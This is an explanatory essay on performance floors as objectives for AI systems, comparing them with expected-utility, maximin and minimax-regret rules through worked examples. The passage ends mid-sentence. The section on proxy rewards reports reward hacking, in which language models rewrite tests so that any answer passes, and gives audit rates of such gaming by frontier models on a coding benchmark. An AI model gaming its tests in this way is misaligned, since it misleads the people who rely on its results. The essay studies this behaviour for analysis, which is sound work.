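# Performance floors as AI objectives: requiring good-enough results in every plausible environment

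## What a performance floor is and how it differs from other goals

A performance floor is a goal of the form "score at least τ in every environment in the plausible set". The threshold τ is a score the designers would accept, and the plausible set is the collection of circumstances in which they want to achieve it. Engineers often write requirements like this. For example, a bridge has to carry its rated load in both summer and winter, and good performance in summer doesn't make up for a collapse in January. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems more often define a score and build the system to maximize its average. Whether floors would give safer behavior depends on exactly what they require and how that differs from three other rules for choosing under uncertainty.

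### Agents, environments and scores

An agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a robot, a trading program or a language model that can run software tools. An environment is one complete way the world might work and respond to those actions. Environments can differ in plain facts, such as how often a part fails, or in reactions, such as whether a competitor copies a price cut. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. For example, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) treats a language model as a policy because the model maps each prompt to a probability distribution over possible outputs.

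U(π, e) denotes the score of policy π in environment e. In reinforcement learning, where an agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them, this score is usually the expected total of the rewards, with later rewards counting for less. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the score this way, separately for each environment.

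The score already averages over luck within an environment. A policy that earns 100 when a fair coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails scores 50, so it meets a floor of 50 even though half of its runs earn nothing. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) use one family of thresholds for an option's average reward and another for the reward received on a given try. A designer who cares about every run can treat the coin flip's outcome as part of the environment, so that the floor has to hold on tails too.

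### The four rules

A designer who knew the true environment could choose the policy that scores highest there. Without that knowledge, the instruction "maximize the score" has no definite meaning when different policies score best in different environments. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes this point with two actions and two possible states of the world, and concludes that a decision maker can at most look for a reasonable way to choose. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, had compared criteria for such choices by the axioms they satisfy.

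Expected-utility maximization attaches a probability p(e) to each environment and chooses the policy with the highest weighted average:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{e \in E} p(e)\,U(\pi, e)$$

A performance floor uses no probabilities once the plausible set E is fixed. A policy is acceptable if

$$U(\pi, e) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } e \in E$$

Maximin ranks each policy by its worst score and chooses the policy whose worst score is highest:

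$$\max_{\pi} \min_{e \in E} U(\pi, e)$$

Minimax regret also looks at the worst case, but it measures each score against the best one available in the same environment. That gap is the regret, and the rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{e \in E} \left[ \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', e) - U(\pi, e) \right]$$

Floors, maximin and minimax regret appeal to people who face deep uncertainty, meaning that they cannot credibly assign probabilities to the environments at all.

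These rules have counterparts in AI training. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) matches three ways of generating practice environments with three decision rules. Drawing environments uniformly at random corresponds to expected utility with equal probabilities. Letting an adversary build the environments in which the agent scores lowest corresponds to maximin. The paper's own method trains a second agent alongside the first and has the adversary build environments that widen the gap between their scores, which approximates minimax regret.

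### One table, three different choices

Suppose a firm has an AI agent order its parts. In environment e1 suppliers deliver on time, in e2 deliveries run late, and in e3 the main port shuts. Policy A orders parts just before the firm needs them, B keeps a modest reserve, and C fills the warehouse. The agent must pick one policy and stay with it, and it may not choose at random.

| Policy | e1 (probability 0.6) | e2 (0.3) | e3 (0.1) | Expected score | Worst score | Largest regret |
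|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 0 | 78 | 0 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 40 | 62.5 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 45 | 49.5 | 45 | 50 |

An expected-utility maximizer picks A, which has an expected utility of 78, against 62.5 and 49.5 for the other two options. A's total failure in e3 lowers its expected utility only a little because e3 has a probability of 10 percent. The choice is also fairly stable. If e3 becomes more probable while e1 stays twice as likely as e2, A remains ahead until the probability of e3 passes about 35 percent. If all three environments are equally likely, B has a slightly higher expected utility than A, 55 to 53.3.

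Maximin selects C, whose worst score is 45. Compared with B, C scores 20 points lower in the most likely environment and 5 lower in the next most likely, but 5 higher when the port shuts. *Robust Successor Features* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because of this sort of trade, which amounts to assuming that the environment is adversarial.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best available scores, which are 100 in e1, 60 in e2 and 45 in e3. B falls short of these by 30, 5 and 5. A matches the best scores in e1 and e2 but falls short by 45 in e3, and C falls short by 50 in e1. Minimax regret therefore selects B, because its largest shortfall, 30, is the smallest of the three.

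A floor of 40 rules out A, which scores 0 in e3, and leaves B and C. No policy meets a floor of 46.

Averaging and worst-case reasoning differ partly in degree. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that a sufficiently risk-averse expected-utility maximizer chooses as a worst-case planner would. As risk aversion grows, the worst environment comes to dominate the average, however small its probability, as long as it isn't zero.

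### A floor picks out a set of policies

Each of the other rules ranks the policies and, barring ties, selects one. A floor only sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable. That may be enough for an engineer. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard note that designers who need to meet given specifications may be indifferent among all the designs that do. The economist Herbert Simon's word "satisficing", which means accepting an option that is good enough, describes the same attitude.

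But because a bare floor is indifferent among the policies that meet it, it permits choosing one that does worse than another in every environment. A policy D that scores 40 in all three environments would meet the floor of 40, although C does better in each. According to Manski, decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option when another is at least as good in every state and better in some. A bare floor therefore needs a further rule to select from the policies that pass.

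The further rule the designer adds affects which policy they choose. Between B and C, they would choose B by expected score but C by worst score. Under robust satisficing, they would choose the policy that stays good enough across the widest range of circumstances. Info-gap robustness measures that range as how far the world can differ from the best estimate before the policy's score drops below τ.

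In work on AI, the rule for choosing among options that meet the floor is often to maximize something else. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that steers a language model, one word fragment at a time, toward the most helpful answer whose expected harmlessness score stays above a threshold. The threshold came from a test in which GPT-4 judged a small model's answers. On a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. The method maximizes helpfulness subject to a floor on harmlessness, but that floor applies to an average, not to every environment in a plausible set. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects this kind of objective to worst-case reasoning. It shows that maximizing reward subject to safety thresholds is equivalent to a worst-case problem in which an adversary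 chooses how heavily to penalize each breach.

The height of the threshold τ also determines whether any policy can meet the floor. A policy meets it if its worst score is at least τ, so the floor is feasible if and only if the maximin score, the highest worst score of any policy, is at least τ. In the table the maximin score is 45, so 45 is the highest feasible floor. Anderson and Zachary set up the worst-case problem for costs in the same way, as a search for the smallest bound that some decision can keep costs within in every scenario.

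Setting a floor that is high but still achievable can amount to asking for maximization. If τ is above 40 and at most 45, C is the only acceptable policy, and maximin would also choose C. Reverdy and colleagues describe the same effect for thresholds on average reward, where only the best option satisfies a threshold set above the second-best option's average. To set a modest floor on purpose, a designer needs some idea of what is achievable, which is not always easy to know before the system exists.

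### Absolute and relative floors

The floors so far have been absolute, with the same τ everywhere. A relative floor lets the requirement move with what each environment allows:

$$U(\pi, e) \ge \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', e) - \delta \quad \text{for every } e \in E$$

Here δ is the permitted shortfall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use sets of this form, each containing every policy that comes within a fixed distance of the best in a given environment.

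Lowering δ raises the requirements, and the smallest δ that any policy in the table can meet is 30. The requirements are then 70 in e1, 30 in e2 and 15 in e3. B meets all three, while A fails in e3 and C fails in e1. The smallest feasible δ is the smallest possible value of the largest regret, so minimax regret finds the tightest relative floor that any policy can meet. Similarly, maximin finds the highest absolute floor that any policy can meet.

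An unavoidable loss can lower the highest feasible absolute floor without changing any regret. Suppose the port closure also brings a fine of 50 points that no ordering policy can avoid. The scores in e3 become −50, −10 and −5. The absolute floor of 40 is now infeasible, and the highest feasible one is −5. Every regret stays the same because the fine lowers all the scores in e3 equally. Anderson and Zachary consider this an advantage of regret. Electricity planners, for example, face large costs that depend on how the country ends up heating its homes and hardly at all on the planners' decision. A pure worst-case rule lets those costs influence the choice.

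The maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues give an extreme version. An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's score has an incentive to build mazes whose goal is unreachable. If only reaching the goal earns points, no positive absolute floor is feasible in such a maze, but every policy has zero regret there and meets any relative floor.

That last fact also makes relative floors weak as a safety requirement. With the fine in place, a score of −35 when the port shuts would satisfy a relative floor of δ = 30. The floor guarantees that the agent does nearly as well as any policy could, but it doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be. If some outcomes are intolerable in themselves, only an absolute floor expresses the requirement to avoid them, though there may be no policy that meets it.

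### Why anyone would want floors for AI

All four rules assume that the score U is correct, but designers rarely have a correct score. What they want is called the true reward, and the imperfect measure of it that they give the agent is called the proxy reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which both are easy to see. A language model has to combine a set of numbers to make a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file holds the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right. The model can get the proxy reward either by solving the problem or by rewriting the test so that any answer passes.

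Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy while failing the true reward, as when a run earns 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight small models directly on the proxy, and six did not learn to cheat. The researchers then had models imitate worked examples, about 1.2 percent of which contained cheating, before applying the same reward training. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96 percent of problems.

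Frontier systems also reward hack, at rates that vary widely between releases. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks with automatic tests. The share of passed tasks with confirmed reward hacking was 24 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 73 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 11 percent for Fable 5.1. It was 68 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Test conditions varied, so these figures are better evidence about the particular runs than about fixed traits of the models.

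Training on a proxy assumes that raising the expected proxy reward should also raise the expected true reward, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* explains. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) repeats a definition from Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy "unhackable" when an increase in its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Few practical measures are likely to meet this condition.

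Optimization makes the flaw worse. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study a procedure in which a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. When n is small, the chosen answer is probably better than a random one, but as n becomes very large, it is increasingly likely to be one whose score overstates its quality, just as the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. True quality therefore rises at first and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

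For a broad class of such methods, their theorem shows that the true reward can instead rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and then recover, depending on how the two rewards relate. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a related result for trained models, in which the loss from using a proxy grows with the proxy's error and with how aggressively training optimizes the proxy.

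A threshold is appealing because, if the proxy is a fair guide over its ordinary range and misleading at the top, an agent that stops at "good enough" may never reach the misleading part. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that AI safety researchers have the same worry about "hard optimizers", whose single-minded pursuit of a reward can do damage wherever the reward omits something people care about.

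The other half of the definition, "in every environment", is meant for a designer who is unsure of the right measure. A guarantee that holds across the whole set of candidate measures does not depend on how probable each one is. The designer could instead put probabilities on the candidates and maximize the average, but *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* objects that this only replaces the problem of choosing the right measure with that of choosing the right probabilities.

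### Where the positions divide

Defenders and critics of floors disagree mainly about three questions. One is whether a threshold restrains a capable agent at all. The inequality U(π, e) ≥ τ does not penalize overshooting, and an agent can go to great lengths to ensure a modest result. Vamplew and colleagues observe that a single-objective agent still tries to maximize its objective if the utility merely flattens at high rewards. They suggest a utility that falls once the agent has collected enough reward, which is a different goal from a floor.

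The choice also depends on which environments count as plausible, and somebody has to decide that. If e3 is removed from the table, A becomes the choice under all three ranking rules, with a worst score of 60 and no regret in any environment. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who adopt worst-case rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up choosing a few scenarios just as arbitrarily. The list can also include only environments that somebody thought of, and Manski calls it a list of "known unknowns". *If you don't design for extrapolation you'll extrapolate* describes a further difficulty for AI, which is that a system tested in one set of environments will go on to work in a much larger set, possibly including environments that it creates itself.

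An agent can meet a floor without doing what the designer wanted. Stopping short of the maximum score helps only if the problem arises near that maximum. It doesn't in the number game of Khalifa and colleagues, where the proxy was a pass-or-fail threshold from the start. An agent can pass that test by rewriting it as surely as by doing the arithmetic.

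## The case for maximizing expected utility

The case for maximizing expected utility starts from conditions on an agent's preferences that seem hard to reject. Theorems show that an agent meeting those conditions chooses as if it assigned a probability to every environment and a utility to every outcome, then picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Worst-case rules violate at least one of the conditions, so defenders of expected utility ask which one a designer would give up and whether the designer would accept the consequences.

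### What the axioms require

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. Their agent ranks gambles whose chances it knows. As the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski summarizes it, four axioms are enough to make the agent a maximizer of some expected utility. Completeness means that the agent either prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it prefers L to M and M to N, it also prefers L to N. Under continuity, if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble into both options never reverses a preference:

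$$L \succ M \iff pL + (1-p)N \succ pM + (1-p)N \qquad (0 < p \le 1)$$

The utilities come from the agent's own choices. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. If the agent is indifferent between outcome x and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best outcome and a 20 percent chance of the worst, then x has a utility of 0.8. Continuity guarantees that such a percentage exists. Independence lets us replace x with its matching gamble wherever x appears in a more complicated one. After these replacements, every gamble is equivalent to one between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers whichever gives the best outcome a higher chance. The theorem doesn't require utility to keep rising with money or any other quantity, so an agent that stops caring about increases above some level can satisfy the axioms too.

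This theorem assumes known chances, which a designer under deep uncertainty lacks. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption. His agent ranks acts, each of which gives an outcome for every possible state of the world. His central axiom, the sure-thing principle, says that the choice between two acts should not depend on states in which they have the same outcome. If two ordering policies lead to the same outcome when the port shuts, the firm should choose between them by how they do when it stays open. Savage also assumed a complete and transitive ranking, tastes that do not vary with the state, and some technical conditions. From these assumptions he derived a utility function and a single set of probabilities. A designer who accepts the axioms will therefore choose as if they had probabilities, even if they claim to have none.

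The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences will pay a small fee each time to swap L for N, N for M, and M for L again. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* points out that this defense of maximizing expected utility is a worst-case argument, since it imagines an adversary who offers the trades. A commenter replied that no adversary is necessary, because the agent pays for prospects it could have had for free whenever it acts on its circular preferences.

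That reply is convincing about transitivity, but maximin is already transitive because it ranks policies by a single number. Completeness is more controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think that rationality does not require it, though most decision theorists want it to be at least possible to complete incomplete preferences without violating the other axioms. Independence, or the sure-thing principle in Savage's version, is the axiom that separates averaging from worst-case planning.

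### A prior for every sensible policy

Another statistician, Abraham Wald, reached a similar conclusion in the 1940s without any axioms about preferences. A policy is undominated if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. One form of Wald's complete class theorem applies when there are finitely many environments and the agent may choose among its policies at random. It shows that every undominated policy maximizes the expected score for some prior, meaning some assignment of probabilities to the environments.

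The proof is geometric. With three environments, each policy is a point in space whose coordinates are its scores. Choosing randomly between policies achieves the scores between their points, so the achievable scores form a solid without dents. An undominated policy lies on the surface of this solid, and a plane can touch it there with the whole solid on one side. The tilt of the plane gives a weight for each environment, and scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives the prior.

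In the supplier example, filling the warehouse (policy C) guaranteed a score of 45, the highest feasible floor. An agent certain that the port will shut also picks C. Even without certainty, C has the highest expected score whenever the probability of a closure is above 75 percent, if on-time deliveries stay twice as likely as late ones. At 90 percent, C averages 45.5, B 42.5 and A less than 9.

A defender of expected utility would count this result against the floor of 45. A firm that insists on that floor acts as if it thinks the port will probably shut. If its managers believe that, they can state that belief and maximize expected utility. If they put the chance at 10 percent, as in the original table, they give up 13 points of expected score relative to B to raise the worst score from 40 to 45. Scores below 45 may be disastrous, but then the utility function should reflect that. Maximizing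 expected utility with a prior that gives every environment some probability also never selects a dominated policy, whereas a floor alone can.

However, the theorem can fail when the agent cannot randomize. Suppose such an agent has another policy that scores 80, 57 and 15. None of A, B and C dominates it. But a coin flip between A and B would average 85, 57.5 and 20, so under any prior at least one of them beats the new policy. A designer with a floor of 15 could reasonably consider this policy, even though it doesn't maximize expected utility under any prior. Even where the theorem applies, it only shows that a suitable prior exists. A designer may not be able to find that prior without first working out which policy they want.

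### Ellsberg's urn and worst-case preferences

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that break the sure-thing principle and argued that a reasonable person could make them. In one version, an urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent can make four bets:

| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
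| On black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| On red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| On black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| On red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

The chooser in Ellsberg's example prefers a bet on black to a bet on red, but prefers a bet on red or yellow to a bet on black or yellow. No probabilities fit both choices, since the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the opposite. The two pairs of bets differ only in what a yellow ball pays, and within each pair both bets pay the same on yellow.

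Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave axioms for an agent that chooses this way. It holds a set 𝒫 of probability distributions and values each act f by its lowest expected utility:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

If 𝒫 contains every distribution that gives black a probability of one third, this formula produces the last column of the table and both of Ellsberg's preferences. The axioms keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, but require independence only when the third ingredient in a mixture is a constant payoff. They add uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. For example, a bet on red and a bet on yellow each have a lowest expected payoff of 0. An equal mixture of the two pays 5 on any ball that isn't black, so its expected payoff is 3.33 under every distribution in the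 set. The mixture does better because the two bets hedge each other, which a constant payoff cannot do.

Each distribution in the set can count as an environment, so requiring V(f) to be at least τ sets a performance floor. Worst-case planning therefore has its own axioms, and citing Savage's theorem does not refute it. Critics have a better argument about what happens when the agent learns something partway through a plan.

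### Changed plans and unwanted information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, which appeared in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, work through several such cases. In one, the agent wins 10 if the ball is yellow and must otherwise bet on black or red. Before the draw, it plans to bet on red, because that plan has a lowest expected payoff of 6.67, against 3.33 for black. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. Updating every distribution by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, puts the probability of red between 0 and two thirds and that of black between one third and 1. The lowest expected payoff is now 3.33 for black and 0 for red, so the agent switches to black.

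If the agent doesn't foresee the switch, it can lose money for certain. Suppose it can either take the bet on black or yellow for free or pay a small fee for the choice just described. It pays the fee because it plans to bet on red, but then it bets on black, so it has paid for a bet it could have had for free. An agent that does foresee the switch would, on these numbers, pay up to 3.33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. An expected-utility maximizer has neither problem. Its choice after updating matches the plan it made in advance, and free information can't hurt it because it can always ignore what it learns.

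The agent could instead commit to its original plan, but then money it has already spent affects its choices. Suppose the prize for yellow is for sale. The agent buys it at a price of 3 and bets on red, but at a price of 4 it declines and bets on black. Once it knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two situations differ only in what it has already paid, yet it bets differently. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as the kind of mistake that economics courses teach students to avoid.

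Floors have the same difficulty if the agent applies them again at every step. The plan to bet on red meets a floor of 5 before the draw, but after the news neither bet does, so the agent's goal becomes infeasible partway through a plan that satisfied it. Applying the floor once, to the whole policy, avoids this, but the agent must then stick with red because of the case where it draws a yellow ball, even though it knows it did not draw one.

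Theorists have tried to repair worst-case preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff let the agent discard the distributions that would make it abandon its plan. In the urn, these are the distributions that give red a probability below one sixth. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that an agent with a different plan would then draw different beliefs from the same evidence. Epstein and Schneider identify the situations in which no reversal can occur. In the urn, learning whether the ball is black cannot cause a reversal, but learning whether it is yellow can. A published reply, *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, argues that many of the criticisms do not apply to newer models, and that Ellsberg's urn is a poor guide to why reasonable people are cautious when they lack probabilities.

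The criticism also has acknowledged limits. It sets aside minimax regret and theories that allow incomplete preferences. It explains Ellsberg's choices as a habit people bring from situations where an opponent can rig the odds, and it accepts that caution is rational in those situations. The 2009 *Rejoinder* concedes that Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities and update them, do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable. Consistency over time is an advantage of expected utility, but a perfectly consistent agent can still start from a bad prior.

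### The optimizer's curse

In practice, a maximizer also has to rely on estimates of each option's expected utility. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even when each individual estimate is unbiased.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options by picking the one with the higher estimated value, and both are actually worth 50. Each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, independently of the other. In three cases out of four, at least one estimate is 60, so the agent expects 60. Otherwise it expects 40. On average it expects 55 and gets 50. If both estimates always had the same error, it would expect 50 on average.

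The general proof is short. Let v be an option's true value and v̂ its estimate, let i be the option with the highest estimate and let j be the one that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_i - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j$$

The first step holds because j is at least as valuable as i, and the second because i has the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the disappointment on the left therefore averages at least zero.

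The average disappointment grows with the number of options. With equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a figure of about 2 for thirty. Disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly best, though more slowly than the original paper reported. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The agent picks the best of those three 73 percent of the time.

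Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian remedy, which is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and pull it toward what the agent would have expected beforehand. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the revised estimate is

$$m + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(\hat v - m)$$

where m is the prior mean, σ_v the spread of true values and σ_ε the spread of the error. Suppose that options of some kind are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Option X has an estimate of 70 and an error of 10, and option Y an estimate of 80 and an error of 20. The revised estimates are 60 for X and 56 for Y, so the agent should take X. If the prior is right, the disappointment disappears on average. The agent is still maximizing expected utility, only with better estimates.

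### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the agent wrongly believes that true values have a standard deviation of 40. Its revised estimates are about 69 for X and 74 for Y, so it chooses Y and expects 74, although Y is worth 56 on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, accepts that the Bayesian remedy works but asks where its probabilities would come from. Experience can supply them for familiar options but is less helpful for a powerful optimizer because, as the *AISC team report* on limiting optimization observes, the actions that look best are usually very different from those the designers have data on.

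Leaving something out of the utility function causes a different problem. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which an agent maximizes a proxy that omits some of what matters. In one example, the true utility is happiness x plus beauty y, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. An agent that maximizes x alone drives y to zero and ends with a true utility of about 4.25. That is a loss if the agent started at x = y = 3, where true utility is 6, but a small gain if it started at x = y = 2, where true utility is 4, so an incomplete proxy does not always make things worse.

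A Bayesian can answer that the agent should have been unsure whether beauty matters, and in this example that is a good answer. An agent that gives beauty a 50 percent chance of counting would maximize x + y/2 and reach a true utility of 6.47, when the best possible is 6.64. With a 10 percent chance, it would reach about 5.05. With no chance, it would reach 4.25, as before.

The agent does well here only because the right utility function is among those it considers. Demski (2019) argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that Bayesian guarantees often depend on this assumption, and that an agent smaller than the world it reasons about cannot rely on it. Even including the right function is not always enough. The compromise works in the example because each extra unit of happiness takes more resources than the last. If the resources only required x + y to be at most 5, an agent that gave beauty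 a 50 percent chance would still produce none. Demski calculates that, in the worst case, the true utility function needs more than half the total weight to be guaranteed any influence on the agent's choice. A commenter replied that the loss is likely to be limited if the agent knows that neglecting any one important thing is very bad.

Performance floors are also subject to the curse. Marks (2013) shows in *The Satisficer's Curse* that an agent also overvalues options it picks because their estimates exceed a threshold. In the example with two options worth 50, an agent with a floor of 55 accepts only the option estimated at 60, which then falls below the floor. With a floor of 45, the agent accepts the same option and overestimates it by the same 10 points, but the true value of 50 meets the floor.

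## The case for robust satisficing

A designer under deep uncertainty has little reason to trust any particular prior. Robust satisficing is meant to work without one, by choosing the option that stays good enough across the widest range of circumstances. Planners of water supplies, flood defenses and energy policy already use methods based on this idea, though philosophers have only recently examined it.

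### From Simon to deep uncertainty

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon's satisficer instead sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. A shopper might want a ripe, unblemished apple for under three dollars a pound and take the first one they find. This rule saves effort, which people with limited time and computing ability need to do. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) find that research on satisficing has since divided into two largely unconnected literatures.

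Robust satisficing keeps the aspiration level but gives a different reason for it. Under deep uncertainty, the planner lacks evidence that faster calculation can't supply. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a range of such cases. In the mildest, people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how probable each one is. In more severe cases, the science is too weak to support a good list, and in the most severe, people don't know what they are failing to consider. Robust satisficing requires a list, so it suits the milder cases best.

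### How RAND tests a plan

The best-developed method is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues created at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as ordinary analysis run backward. Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and then finding the best plan for it.

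Decision-makers first state their goals, the main uncertainties and one or more candidate plans. Analysts run a computer model on hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and record how each plan performs under every combination. They then use a statistical search to find the conditions that best separate the failures from the successes. The participants use these conditions to propose better plans, weigh the improvements against their costs, and repeat the process until they settle on a plan.

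RAND applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan aimed to increase groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, but it ignored climate change. Starting in 2007, RAND simulated the plan out to 2030 in 200 cases that differed in climate, the cost of imported water and how well the agency carried out its plan. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, exceeded its best estimate by at least 20 percent.

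The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. Three conditions explained the failures: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least 3 percent less of it seeping into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imports than the agency expected. The plan was in serious trouble only when all three occurred.

RAND then tested a version that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose this version with some extra early spending on recycling and on storing water for dry years, which left 25 failures. Adding every early improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures, but that plan was the hardest to carry out.

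The chosen plan misses the cost goal in about one in eight of those 200 cases, so it doesn't meet a performance floor over them. The agency was willing to pay for robustness only up to a point. A performance floor would have required it to keep improving the plan until no failures remained, or to lower its standard.

A second RAND study examined a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which Congress was debating whether to renew in 2007. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from nothing to the whole uninsured loss, along with 16 other quantities, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions. The two agencies would have reached the opposite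 conclusion if they had assumed almost any other payment. An expected-utility analyst could have caught the same mistake by putting probabilities on the payment, so the study is better evidence for testing assumptions than for any particular rule of choice.

### The norm and when it applies

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice. In their example of saving for retirement, a maximizer asks which investments have the highest expected return, while a robust satisficer decides that $1 million would be enough and asks which investments will produce it under the widest range of conditions. Ben-Haim's info-gap theory provides a formal measure of that range.

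They prefer the second question mainly when nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to the outcomes. A student choosing a college may not know whether the best biology professor will leave, or whether biology will still appeal after a year. The student could invent probabilities, but Schwartz and colleagues think this can mislead people. They cite the sellers of subprime securities, who assumed that defaults were uncorrelated when nobody knew the correlations. They add that the same problem arises when an outcome depends on a rival's decision and no relevant history exists.

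The evidence must also be too limited to show which college is best, however hard the student works. In that case, they argue, robust satisficing is the correct standard even for someone with unlimited computing power. If more work could identify the best college, satisficing would just be a sensible shortcut, as it was for Simon.

They would sometimes use robust satisficing even when probabilities are available. For example, several excellent colleges may be so close in expected quality that ranking them is a waste of effort, yet differ a lot in how well they would suit the student if things went wrong.

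The choice of threshold matters a great deal, as the supplier example shows. Suppose on-time deliveries stay twice as likely as late ones, but the firm has no idea how probable a port closure is. For each policy, the table gives the closure probabilities at which its expected score reaches each of three possible thresholds, and those at which it has the highest expected score.

| Policy | At least 45 | At least 50 | At least 70 | Highest of the three |
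|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (orders just in time) | up to 48% | up to 42% | up to 19% | below 35% |
| B (modest reserve) | up to 80% | up to 60% | never | 35% to 75% |
| C (full warehouse) | always | only at 0% | never | above 75% |

The most robust policy is C for a threshold of 45, B for 50 and A for 70. A firm that insists on 70 would therefore choose A, which scores zero if the port shuts. Robust satisficing protects against missing the threshold but doesn't take into account how badly a policy misses it. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish their norm from worst-case planning, which they describe as insurance against disaster, while their norm is meant to secure a good enough result if any of a large number of things happen.

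A policy that reaches the threshold under every distribution, as C does at 45 in the table, meets a performance floor and gets the highest possible rating under robust satisficing. At a threshold of 50, no policy meets the floor, so a floor would give no guidance, but robust satisficing still recommends B.

### Does counting circumstances bring probabilities back?

Mogensen and Thorstad start from the objection that the policy that looks best on best-guess probabilities may be catastrophic in expectation on others that the evidence doesn't rule out. The philosopher John Broome recommends the best-guess approach for climate policy, with policymakers assigning the best probabilities they can and maximizing expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad picture all the admissible probability distributions as a committee with one member for each distribution, so that maximizing on a best guess means following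 one member and ignoring the rest.

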